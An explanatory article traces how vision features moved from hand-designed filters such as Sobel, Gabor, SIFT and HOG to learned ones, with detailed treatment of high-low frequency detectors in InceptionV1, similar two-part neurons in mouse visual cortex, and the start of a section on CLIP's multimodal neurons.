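# Learned features in vision models that no hand designer anticipated

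## What did vision features designed by hand look like?

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that tries to extract useful information from images, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, where the pedestrians are in a street scene, or which part of an X-ray shows a tumour. A computer receives an image as a grid of brightness values. A single value means almost nothing, and the same dog in shade and in sun produces two grids with few values in common. Vision systems therefore work from features, which are properties of an image that the system measures and uses, such as a vertical edge at some spot or the amount of fine texture in some region.

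For decades engineers designed most vision features by hand. Since 2012 the leading systems have been neural networks, which learn their features from large collections of images. Many of the learned features were familiar, but engineers had not anticipated others, and researchers have spent years finding these, trying to name them and arguing over whether they are real parts of the networks. The unanticipated features also bear on an old complaint that nobody can understand or check a system whose features were learned. That complaint rests on a comparison with hand-designed features, so it helps to know how those worked.

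### Edges, stripes and histograms

A hand-designed feature is one whose formula an engineer wrote down. Edge filters are the simplest. A filter is a small grid of numbers that the computer lays over each patch of the image, multiplying every pixel by the number on top of it and adding up the products. The Sobel filter for vertical edges, from the 1960s, has the column −1, −2, −1 on the left, zeros in the middle and 1, 2, 1 on the right. On a patch of uniform brightness, the sum is zero. On a patch with brightness 10 down its left column and 200 down its right, the sum is 4 × 190 = 760. An engineer can tell without testing any images that brightening the whole picture by a fixed amount won't change these sums, because the nine numbers in the filter add up to zero.

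A Gabor filter responds to stripes of a certain width and tilt. Its numbers follow a formula:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's coordinates after a rotation by some angle θ. The cosine produces alternating positive and negative bands, with λ setting their spacing and φ shifting them sideways. The exponential makes the bands fade away from the centre. σ controls how quickly they fade, and γ controls how elongated the patch is. Engineers usually ran a bank of these filters at several angles and spacings. Neuroscientists had found that the same formula fits many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes, which gave the choice some support from biology.

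David Lowe introduced SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, in 1999 to recognize the same physical point in two photographs. SIFT searches each image at several magnifications for distinctive points and gives each one a reference direction based on how brightness changes around it. It then divides the area around the point into a 4 × 4 grid and records how much brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers per point. Because SIFT measures size and angle relative to the point itself, these numbers stay nearly the same when the photographer tilts the camera or steps back.

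HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, makes a similar record of an entire window instead of a few chosen points. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published it in 2005 as a way to find pedestrians. The gradient at a pixel has a strength (how steeply brightness changes there) and an angle (the direction of steepest increase). HOG divides the window into cells of 8 × 8 pixels. Within each cell, it groups the gradients by angle into nine bins of 20 degrees each and adds up the strengths in each bin. Opposite directions share a bin, so a dark coat against a pale wall gives the same result as a pale coat against a dark wall.

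Four pixels are enough to do a cell by hand. In this patch they are the ones in bold.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 65 | 85 |
| 40 | **50** | **80** | 110 |
| 60 | **70** | **90** | 46 |
| 75 | 90 | 70 | 40 |

The horizontal part of a gradient is the right neighbour minus the left one, and the vertical part is the lower neighbour minus the upper one. For the pixel with value 50, that gives 80 − 40 = 40 and 70 − 40 = 30. The strength is √(40² + 30²) = 50, and the angle, whose tangent is 30/40, is 36.9 degrees.

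| Pixel | Horizontal | Vertical | Strength | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 36.9° |
| 80 | 60 | 25 | 65 | 22.6° |
| 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 53.1° |
| 90 | −24 | −10 | 26 | 202.6°, folded to 22.6° |

A crude histogram puts each strength into the bin that contains its angle. The bin from 20 to 40 degrees holds 50 + 65 + 26 = 141, the bin from 40 to 60 holds 50, and the other seven hold nothing. Dalal and Triggs used a smoother rule that splits each pixel's strength between the two bins with the nearest centres. An angle of 36.9 degrees lies about a third of the way from the centre at 30 to the centre at 50, so 17.2 of that pixel's strength goes to the upper bin and 32.8 to the lower. Applying this rule to all four pixels gives the nine bins values of 33.6, 90.2, 59.4, 7.8 and five zeros. These values correspond to a steep edge that leans roughly 30 to 35 degrees off the vertical.

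Doubling the light in the scene doubles every gradient, so the last step groups neighbouring cells into two-by-two blocks and divides each block's numbers by the length of the vector they form. For this cell alone, the length is 113.4, and dividing by it gives 0.30, 0.80, 0.52 and 0.07, which would be the same in any light. A pedestrian window of 64 × 128 pixels yields 3,780 such numbers, and a classifier learns from examples how much weight to give each. A patient person could compute all 3,780 on paper, but might not be able to predict the classifier's output.

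Visual words added a layer on top of SIFT descriptors. An engineer would collect descriptors from many photographs and run k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters, perhaps a thousand. Each cluster centre became a "word", though nobody had picked these words and most of them had no name. A photograph was then reduced to counts of these words, much as a search engine might reduce a document to its word frequencies.

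Vision systems in the hand-designed era also had learned components. Yann LeCun's lecture slides (2013) show the mainstream object recognition system of 2006 to 2012 as three stages. The first, SIFT or HOG, was fixed. K-means or a related method fitted the second to unlabelled images, and the third, a classifier, learned from labels. LeCun, who had worked on neural networks for vision since the 1980s, was arguing for replacing the fixed stage, partly because of the expert effort needed to design it.

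### Filters that nobody fills in

Like the Sobel filter, a convolutional neural network slides a small grid of numbers over the image, multiplies and adds. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) describes a design in which each stage starts with a bank of such filters. A simple non-linear function follows, typically one that replaces negative results with zero. A pooling step then merges nearby results so that small shifts of the image matter less. The output of one stage is the input of the next.

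The numbers in the filters, called weights, start out random. During training the program runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes a loss L, which measures how far the output is from the correct label. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out, for every weight w, how much L would change if w changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

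where η is the size of the step. Then comes the next batch of photographs, and so on for a very large number of steps. Nothing in this procedure mentions edges. A filter becomes an edge detector if being one lowered the loss.

A neuron is one unit of a network layer. In a convolutional network, that means one channel, a single filter applied at every position of the image. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector, a list with one entry per neuron. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons treated as one feature, for example 0.8 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.6 times the second's. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed studying networks neuron by neuron, claims that a network's features correspond to directions. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight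 is 1 and all the others are 0.

Learned filters were an old idea, but they had performed poorly on photographs. In the late 1980s LeCun trained a convolutional network to read handwritten zip codes, and a timeline in LeCun (2013) dates the use of such networks to detect faces and people from raw pixels to as early as 1993. General object recognition was much harder. LeCun (2009) compared a convolutional network with SIFT features on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 categories. With 30 training images per category, the network got 29.0 percent right, while SIFT features with a standard classifier got 64.6 percent. LeCun's explanation was that the network had too many weights to learn from so few labelled examples.

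The 2012 ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, which they had trained on graphics processors. With five guesses allowed per image, AlexNet missed the correct label on 15.3 percent of images and the runner-up missed it on 26.2 percent.

After that, vision researchers largely stopped writing features by hand. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field that draws on interviews with French computer scientists, traces how the craft moved from features to architecture: how many layers to use, how many neurons to put in each, how to connect them, and what loss to minimize. People also still chose the categories. The builders of ImageNet took theirs from WordNet, an existing dictionary database, and paid thousands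 of online workers to sort pictures into them. A designed vocabulary is a list of concepts that people fix in advance for building, labelling or checking a vision system. AlexNet had a designed vocabulary of 1,000 entries for its outputs but none for its intermediate layers.

Much of the research on learned features concerns three later networks. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google built in 2014 and trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with their captions from about 400 million pairs collected from the internet. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from 142 million images without labels or captions. People designed less of the training vocabulary for each successive network, from a fixed list of categories to whatever people wrote in captions to no words at all.

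### What people expected training to find

For the first layer, expectations were specific and turned out to be right. They went back to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented stripes. Their method, sparse coding, treats a small patch of a photograph x as a sum of basic patterns φ₁, φ₂ and so on, each multiplied by a coefficient a₁, a₂ and so on. In its commonest form it looks for the patterns and coefficients that minimize

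‖x − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

over many patches. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the patch. The second penalizes the use of many patterns at once, so that each patch ends up as a sum of only a few. The computer alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current patterns and adjusting the patterns to suit those coefficients.

Olshausen and Field gave the method only natural images, and it learned small, localized, oriented stripes that were in effect Gabor filters. This is plausibly because natural scenes contain many contours, and an edge-shaped pattern can account for most of a patch containing a contour with a single coefficient. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, credit the result with supporting the hypothesis that the brain codes sensory data efficiently, and with starting the field of sparse dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoders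 that researchers now use to decompose network activations descend from this work.

Later work repeated the finding with other methods. LeCun (2010) showed 256 filters of 12 × 12 pixels, learned from patches of natural photographs under a similar sparsity penalty, and these also resembled Gabor filters. The same kind of training on handwritten digits produced pen strokes instead, which suggests that the stripes come from the statistics of photographs rather than from the algorithm alone. AlexNet was trained to predict correct labels, with no term for reconstruction, yet its 96 first-layer filters were also mostly oriented stripes, with some blobs of colour.

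Engineers had written down a formula, neuroscientists had fitted it to the cortex, and two quite different learning procedures had both produced it. This agreement was reassuring, but it only concerned the first layer. For later layers, researchers had a general picture in which edges combine into shapes, shapes into parts and parts into objects. Nobody had a list of what a network's third or fifth layer should contain, so there was plenty of room for features that no one had anticipated.

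### The opacity objection

The opacity objection is that nobody can understand a system with learned features, so nobody can check or trust it as they can a hand-designed one. People who hold this view might argue that the engineer who wrote SIFT can explain the purpose of every step and can tell from its construction, without running a test, whether rotating an image will change the numbers it produces. When the system fails, someone can find the step responsible and repair it. By this argument, AlexNet is different because no one chose any of its about 60 million weights, and no one can give a reason for any of them. Such a network could do well on every test photograph while relying on something absurd, and its makers would have no way to know, since a test covers only the images that somebody thought to include.

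It is hard to establish how many vision researchers argued this way in 2012. The best first-hand testimony comes from an anonymous computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed in March 2018. He describes the October 2012 conference at which Krizhevsky presented AlexNet. The experts there, he recalls, felt they had to be able to justify each choice in a system and understand the features it used. Then a newcomer arrived with "a big black box of deep learning" and beat them all. Someone asked whether the models were invariant when the image moved, the sort of property a SIFT engineer could derive from the design. By his account, Krizhevsky did not understand the question, and LeCun answered it from the back of the room. The researcher was speaking more than five years later and clearly enjoyed telling the story, and the error rates he quoted from memory don't match the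 published ones. His account is decent evidence that some experts felt this way, but it can't show how common the objection was.

The same interviews also record other complaints that are easy to confuse with this one. Through the 2000s, machine-learning theorists attacked neural networks for being non-convex, meaning that training might settle on mediocre weights, with no guarantee that they were the best available. That complaint is about finding weights, and even a method guaranteed to find its optimum can produce a classifier that no one can understand. Other researchers ignored neural networks simply because they worked no better than the alternatives. AlexNet ended that argument but did not address the worry about understanding. Cardon and colleagues describe the advocates of neural networks as having persuaded the field to give up intelligibility in exchange for handling complicated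 data better, which suggests that both sides knew they were making a trade-off.

The objection depends on two inferences, from "nobody designed this feature" to "nobody understands it", and from there to "nobody can check the system". The first fails for AlexNet's striped filters, which nobody designed but any vision engineer of the time would have recognized. The second is doubtful in general, since doctors have long tested and prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody could explain. The objection should be most convincing when a network relies on features that nobody had thought of, and a feature can be unexpected in three ways.

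### Unlisted, unnamed and imperceptible

An unlisted feature is one that is missing from the designed vocabulary. For example, an airline's form for lost luggage has boxes for size, colour and brand, but none for the red ribbon that the owner tied to the handle. Anyone can see and name the ribbon, but the person who drew up the form didn't think of it. Olah and colleagues report something similar in InceptionV1. One might have guessed that the network would contain curve detectors, but the researchers did not anticipate its detectors for coarse texture on one side and fine texture on the other. These seemed simple once the researchers had worked out what they were. A check that covers only listed features will miss an unlisted one, though adding it to the list can be enough to fix this.

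People can agree on when a feature is present even if they have no word for it. Most people can recognize a friend at the far end of a street by her walk, long before they can see her face, but would struggle to describe the walk to a stranger. They could still point to it, imitate it, or sort videos by whether they show it. But a feature without a name is awkward to write into a specification or a safety report.

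An imperceptible feature depends on information that people do not see. For example, a television remote control sends commands as flashes of infrared light, which people cannot see but many phone cameras can record. As this example shows, something imperceptible can still have a name. In a digital photograph, the equivalent would be a pattern of pixel differences that a network could measure and use but that is too faint for people to notice. Looking at the images that activate a neuron may then tell a person nothing, or may suggest a wrong explanation based on what is visible in them. To check such a feature, someone has to change the hidden information deliberately and measure how the network responds.

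## What does a high-low frequency detector do, and was it unforeseen?

InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are a good first case because researchers have traced them down to individual weights. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen of them among the 256 neurons of mixed3a, the network's fourth layer. Spatial frequency is how often brightness rises and falls over a given distance. A tweed jacket in sharp focus has a high spatial frequency, and the blurred wall behind it has a low one. Each detector responds strongly when a high-frequency area lies next to a low-frequency area at a particular angle.

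Nobody wrote these filters, so there is no specification to check that description against. Schubert and colleagues tested it with artificial images, photographs and synthetic patterns, and then by reading the weights.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Feature visualization produces an image that activates a chosen neuron strongly. It uses the same backpropagation as training, but training holds the image fixed and changes the weights, whereas feature visualization holds the weights fixed and changes the image. The program starts from random noise x and works out how much the neuron's activation a would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

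x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

After many steps, the noise has turned into a picture. The picture for each of the fifteen neurons has a dense, fine pattern on one side and a smooth, coarse one on the other, with the dividing line at a different angle for each neuron. Schubert and colleagues stress that this is causal evidence. The program changes a pixel only because the change raises the neuron's activation, so whatever appears in the picture helps activate the neuron.

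A single picture could still mislead, since a neuron might respond to several unrelated things and the optimization might find only one of them. So Schubert and colleagues also optimized pictures in batches, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences among them. The contrast between fine and coarse appeared in every picture. Some other patterns formed along the dividing line, but they thought these probably lay outside the area that really affects the neuron.

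Optimized pictures don't look like photographs, so they don't establish what a neuron responds to in practice. To find out, the researchers collected dataset examples by running ImageNet photographs through the network and keeping the patches that activated a neuron most. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. A watermark is fine detail on a smoother area but not the edge of an object, so the neurons respond to more than object edges.

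The patch of the photograph with the microphone contains a change in texture, but probably also a change in brightness and colour, and the neuron might be responding to any of these. Schubert and colleagues therefore drew synthetic patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and varied only the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. They plotted tuning curves for each neuron, which show how its response changes as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have long made such graphs for animal neurons, for instance by showing stripes at different tilts.

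Each detector responded only to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full circle. They need all 360 degrees because a half-turn moves the fine texture to the opposite side, which makes a different input. Stripes look the same after a half-turn, so stripe detectors have to cover only 180 degrees.

### Reading the weights

Everything so far concerns only the neuron's input and output. In an artificial network, researchers can also read the weight of every connection. A neuron in mixed3a has a small grid of weights for each neuron in the layer below, and the grid shows where in the patch that input raises the neuron's activation and where it lowers it.

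The detectors could have got their angles in at least two ways. The previous layer might already have contained cruder detectors for the same change in texture, each with its own angle, and mixed3a might only have refined them. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors this way, from smaller curve detectors. Alternatively, the previous layer might have contained only general detectors for fine or coarse texture, with the angle coming from where the weights place them.

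The weights support the second explanation. In detector 110, most of the strong connections fell into two groups. One group had positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the other had the reverse. The other detectors showed the same pattern at other angles. The researchers were surprised that the groups contained the same neurons in every detector. One group generally responded to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the columns of weights had a 1-2-1 pattern like that of the Sobel filter. A high-low frequency detector is roughly a Sobel filter that operates on texture instead of brightness.

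To check the grouping, they factorized the weights, meaning that they approximated a large table of numbers by products of shorter lists. If w(c, p) is the weight from neuron c at position p, the approximation is

w(c, p) ≈ h(c) · s(p) + l(c) · t(p)

Here h and l list how much each earlier neuron contributes, and s and t map where in the patch that contribution raises or lowers the response. Only the maps may contain negative numbers, so the method is a one-sided version of non-negative matrix factorization. A small table with invented numbers shows how it works.

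| Earlier neuron | Responds to | Weight on left | Weight on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fine weave | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| B | fine dots | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | soft blur | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | broad bands | −0.3 | 0.3 |

The factorization gives h = (0.8, 0.4, 0, 0) with the map s = (1, −1), and l = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.3) with the map t = (−1, 1). If negative numbers were allowed in the lists, a single list, (0.8, 0.4, −0.6, −0.3), would reproduce the whole table with the map (1, −1). The ban on negative numbers splits that list in two, so getting two factors is partly a consequence of the method. But the network, not the method, makes the neurons of one factor respond to fine texture and those of the other to coarse texture.

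Each list defines a direction in the earlier layer, which can be tested like a neuron. Feature visualization produced a generic fine pattern for one direction and a generic coarse pattern for the other. Schubert and colleagues call these directions the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. The researchers then measured how both directions responded to single-frequency patterns at many rotations. The responses depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the rotation, as expected if the angle comes from the arrangement.

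InceptionV1 passes the signal through a small number of neurons between these two layers, which may make the factors look cleaner, although similar factors turned up in networks without this bottleneck. The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, so it isn't a pure measure of frequency. One contributor, neuron 181, already detects a contrast between textures and so looks like an exception to the second explanation. If detector 70 were using that contrast, its weights from neuron 181 should form a positive stripe down the middle. They instead follow the layout for fine texture, which suggests that neuron 181 contributes simply because it responds more to fine patterns.

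With the two factors in hand, a detector for fine texture on the left fits on one line:

response = max(0, HF left − HF right − LF left + LF right)

This simplification gives every term the same weight and reduces each side to one number. The values below are again invented.

| Patch | HF left | HF right | LF left | LF right | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured object on the left, blurred background on the right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
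| The same with less difference in focus | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine texture throughout | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two smooth areas, one dark and one pale | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred background on the left, textured object on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0 |

An edge filter would respond strongly to the two smooth areas, because the brightness changes between them. The high-low frequency detector does not respond, because both sides are equally coarse. The last patch also gets zero, but another detector in the family, with the opposite signs, would give it 1.5.

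### Boundaries in the next layer

A neuron survives training because later layers use its output. To find out how high-low frequency detectors are used, Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of the next layer, mixed3b, by the overall strength of their connections to the fifteen detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Of the top 20, eight help detect boundaries, especially those between objects or between an object and its background. Others in the layer respond to bumps, curves, lines or textures. The researchers call boundary detection "by far the primary" use, which is a little strong for eight out of 20, though no other use came close.

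For the most part, the boundary detectors respond the same way whichever side has the finer texture. Neuron 345, for example, responds to boundaries along a vertical line and has strong positive weights from both kinds of high-low frequency detector, fine-left and fine-right. If x is the sum from the table, one detector outputs max(0, x) and its mirror image outputs max(0, −x). Adding the two gives |x|, which is large whenever the texture changes, in either direction. Neuron 345 also takes input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines.

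An object detector can also have negative weights from high-low frequency detectors in places where the object should be continuous, so that a change of texture there lowers the object detector's activation.

All of this evidence comes from connection strengths. A more direct test of the detectors' importance would be to switch off all fifteen and measure how much worse the network became at finding boundaries, but the article reports no such experiment.

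Other networks contain similar detectors. Schubert and colleagues show examples from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the network's layers. They also factorized the weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, and again found one factor for fine texture and one for coarse. A copy of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes rather than objects, has a few likely candidates. In 2020, Olah and colleagues had called their own evidence for such recurrence anecdotal. The 2021 article by Schubert and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because coincidence is less likely to explain a shared construction than a resemblance between pictures. But these networks are all convolutional classifiers of photographs, and the article matches selected examples rather than counting how often the detectors appear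 in a large sample of networks.

### Who might have foreseen it?

Schubert and colleagues write that they would not have expected this feature in advance, and Olah and colleagues admit that it confused them at first. Whether it was unforeseen beyond this small group depends on what others had already measured, and several of its ingredients were decades old.

Photographers know that a lens focuses sharply at only one distance, so a portrait tends to have a crisp face against a soft background. In 1987, Alex Pentland published methods for estimating distance from the amount of blur, an approach that came to be known as depth from defocus. The methods were not meant to find outlines, and they needed either edges known to be sharp in the real scene or a second photograph taken with a different aperture. But they established that a change from crisp to soft gives information about the layout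 of a scene. The psychologists Victor Klymenko and Naomi Weisstein had reported a related effect in people in 1986. Differences in spatial frequency can determine which part of an ambiguous picture looks like an object and which looks like the background, and people often see the finer part as the object.

Jitendra Malik and Pietro Perona's 1990 model of human texture perception comes closer to the detector's mechanism. The model applies a bank of filters for spots and bars of several sizes, replaces negative results with zero and suppresses weak responses near strong ones. It then smooths each filter's responses and measures how steeply they change from place to place. A steep change in any filter's responses marks a boundary between textures. For a filter tuned to fine detail, measuring this change is close to computing HF left − HF right. But the model uses the steepest change found in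 any filter, so it treats a change from fine to coarse texture the same as a change from vertical to horizontal bars of equal fineness. It also doesn't record which side was which.

Malik later helped to build a boundary detector for photographs. Martin, Fowlkes and Malik, in *Learning to Detect Natural Image Boundaries Using Local Brightness, Color, and Texture Cues* (2004), designed features by hand for the changes in brightness, colour and texture that tend to occur at boundaries. They then trained a classifier on images in which people had marked the boundaries, so that it could combine these features into a probability for each place and angle. For texture, the program draws a circle around a pixel and cuts it in half at the chosen angle. It sorts the pixels in each half into a few dozen texture types, found by k-means much as visual words were, and compares the two histograms g and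 h:

χ² = ½ Σ (gᵢ − hᵢ)² / (gᵢ + hᵢ)

Suppose there are only two types of texture, fine and coarse. If the left half is 80 percent fine and the right half 20 percent, each type contributes 0.6² / 1 = 0.36, and the texture gradient is half the sum, or 0.36. Swapping the halves gives the same value, and two halves with the same mixture give zero. The texture gradient responds to every change that a high-low frequency detector responds to, whichever side is finer, and to many others.

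The 2004 feature was broader and did not treat fine against coarse detail as a special case. InceptionV1's detectors are narrower and have a direction, although the next layer largely discards the direction and combines the result with edges and colour contrasts. Martin and colleagues had deliberately designed much the same method, using a classifier to weight several local cues, including a change in texture. Their classifier learned from boundaries that people had marked, whereas InceptionV1 developed boundary detection after training only on photographs labelled with the name of the object.

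An engineer asked in 2005 what helps to find an object's outline could well have answered "a change in texture", and might have mentioned focus. The engineer would have been much less likely to predict a family of neurons a third of the way up a classifier, each comparing fine and coarse texture at its own angle. It is therefore fair to call the arrangement "unforeseen", but the word is too strong for the quantity it measures. Schubert and colleagues come close to this view when, having found the detectors in several networks, they wonder whether the feature is so unnatural after all. They mention photographers' interest in blur and its use as a depth cue in virtual reality.

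### Neurons in the visual cortex of mice

In 2020 Olah and colleagues reported that some neuroscientists had suggested researchers might find high-low frequency detectors in brains, after first finding them in artificial networks. They wrote that if such a prediction came true, it would be extremely strong evidence that different networks tend to learn the same features.

According to the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), textbooks describe two main types of neuron in the primary visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge between light and dark at an exact position, while complex cells respond to an edge at a certain angle anywhere in their part of the visual field. Both depend on differences in brightness. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of selectivity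 in mice without specifying them in advance.

Their method is close to feature visualization, but nobody can run backpropagation through a living brain, so they first made a model of it. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, each for half a second, and used a microscope to record the activity of thousands of neurons at a time. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to each photograph. They then tested these models on photographs they had held back. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71, after correcting for the neurons' random variation.

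They could then optimize images on the model. Starting from noise, they found the single image that should activate a given neuron most. Next they looked for 20 images that should all activate it strongly while differing from one another as much as possible, by minimizing

(1/20) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r\*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image i, and r\* is the predicted response to the best image. The first term penalizes any image whose predicted response is below 85 percent of r\*. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set, which serves the same purpose as the diversity term that Schubert and colleagues used. The neuron's response depends on what stays the same across the 20 images, not on what varies.

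On the second day, the researchers showed the images to the same 500 neurons in the same eight mice. The varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image, against a prediction of 85 percent. As a control, the researchers altered the best image in random directions, keeping the result closer to the original than any of the varied images were. In the 318 neurons that got this test, the altered images produced only 55 percent as much activity as the varied ones. Photographs similarly close to the best image produced 63 percent as much. So the model had found specific ways to change an image while keeping most of the neuron's response.

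Many neurons had a receptive field, the region of the visual field where an image can affect the neuron, with two parts. One part required a fixed pattern, while almost any patch cut from a certain texture would do in the other. Ding and colleagues tested this by building images with the fixed pattern in its place and random samples of the texture in the rest. These produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31 percent for images filled with texture throughout. Blanking out the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced its response to 74 percent of its original level, and blanking out the textured part reduced it to 33 percent.

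The two parts also tended to differ in frequency. In a random sample of 1,200 neurons from six mice, about three quarters had finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part. The researchers then ran more than a million patches from photographs of birds through the model, using hand-drawn outlines of the birds. In the patches that most activated a neuron, the edge of the bird tended to line up with the division between the neuron's two parts. When they replaced bird and background with plain stripes, 99.1 percent of the neurons responded most to a patch with a boundary. At the best boundary, only the frequency changed for 39.2 percent of neurons, only the angle of the stripes changed for 21.6 percent, and both changed for 38.3 percent.

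Several checks suggest that these properties belong to the mouse and not just to the model, which is a convolutional network, a type known to develop high-low frequency detectors. The researchers fitted the model to neural responses, not to object categories. When they put simulated simple and complex cells through the same procedure, the cells showed almost no difference in frequency between the two parts and mostly responded best to uniform stripes. A different model architecture gave similar images, and so did a different way of generating them. Electrode recordings in six more mice showed a similar two-part structure, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the microscope. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says in the University of Göttingen's press release that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". This is well supported for the two-part images, because living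 neurons responded to them. The tests with birds and stripes are weaker evidence, because the researchers ran them only on the model.

In the discussion section of their published paper, Ding and colleagues cite the 2021 article, say that the two-part neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, and suggest that biological and artificial vision may share this way of detecting boundaries. They add that the mouse neurons' preference resembles the human tendency, found by Klymenko and Weisstein, to see the finer region as the object.

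The resemblance has limits. Both halves of the network's detector respond to texture in general, as the tests of the two factors showed. In the mouse neurons, only one part does, usually the finer one, while the other requires a specific pattern in a specific place. The difference in frequency defines the fifteen network neurons but is only a tendency in the mouse, where about a quarter of neurons depart from it. The scale also differs. Mice have poor eyesight, and each cycle of the "fine" stripes in the bird experiment was about 6 to 16 degrees wide, whereas a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. The finding therefore broadly fits the neuroscientists' suggestion, and it is more impressive because the researchers were not looking for it, but it does not show that mice have the same feature.

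The finding in mice counts against one explanation, that high-low frequency detectors are a by-product of cameras. Many ImageNet photographs have blurred backgrounds, so a network trained on them could learn that blur marks the edge of a subject, even if this were useful nowhere else. But the mice had not learned to see from photographs. Fur, leaves and gravel differ in fineness with or without a camera, and a visual system could plausibly benefit from detecting the boundaries between them.

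It is mostly unknown how the mouse neurons get their two parts. Ding and colleagues began to investigate this with MICrONS, which combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its wiring reconstructed by electron microscopy. They compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with 18,162 pairs whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other without connecting. The receiving neuron usually responded to a more varied set of images than the sending neuron did, and the gap was slightly larger in the connected pairs (0.16 against 0.14 on their index of variety). This fits the old idea that the cortex builds flexible neurons out of more rigid ones, but the difference is small and there were only 19 sending neurons. Nobody has yet listed the inputs to a two-part mouse neuron and shown which supply the fine side and which the coarse, as Schubert and colleagues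 did for detector 110.

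## What do CLIP's multimodal neurons respond to?

Unlike high-low frequency detectors, which respond to a pattern visible in the pixels, some neurons in CLIP respond to images that share a subject but no visible pattern, such as a photograph of a man in a red and blue costume, a drawing of a spider and the printed word "spider". CLIP learned from captions, and this kind of training favors grouping images by subject.

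### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. During training, the program takes a batch of images with their captions and scores every image against every caption. The loss for image i is

Lᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

where sᵢⱼ measures how closely the vector of image i lines up with the vector of caption j. A second loss does the same for each caption over all the images. Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and a photograph of a dog scores 4 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the others. Its own caption gets a share of 54.6 / 64.7 = 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. If the 4 and the 2 changed places, the share would fall to 0.11 and the loss would rise to 2.17. Backpropagation adjusts both encoders to lower these losses, so a feature of the image survives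 if it helps to pick the right caption out of the batch.

After training, CLIP can classify images without a fixed list of categories. A user writes some labels, runs them through the text encoder and picks the label whose vector is closest to the image's.

Captions on the internet mention far more than objects. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that captioning a stadium photograph means recognizing the sport and perhaps the players, and that pictures of politicians are hard to caption without knowing who they are. A photograph of a shop with "Bakery" over the door probably has a caption about a bakery, so a feature that responds to the written word also lowers the loss. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read.

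### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh and colleagues studied convolutional versions of CLIP, mainly a mid-sized one called RN50x4. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the Spider-Man neuron, number 244 in the next-to-last layer, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of people in the costume and of real spiders, to comics and spider-shaped icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". The researchers compared it with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

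"Multimodal" here describes the image encoder alone. It receives the word "spider" as pixels, just as it receives a photograph, and the text encoder is not involved. The researchers thought it less interesting that the two encoders' outputs match, since CLIP is trained to match them.

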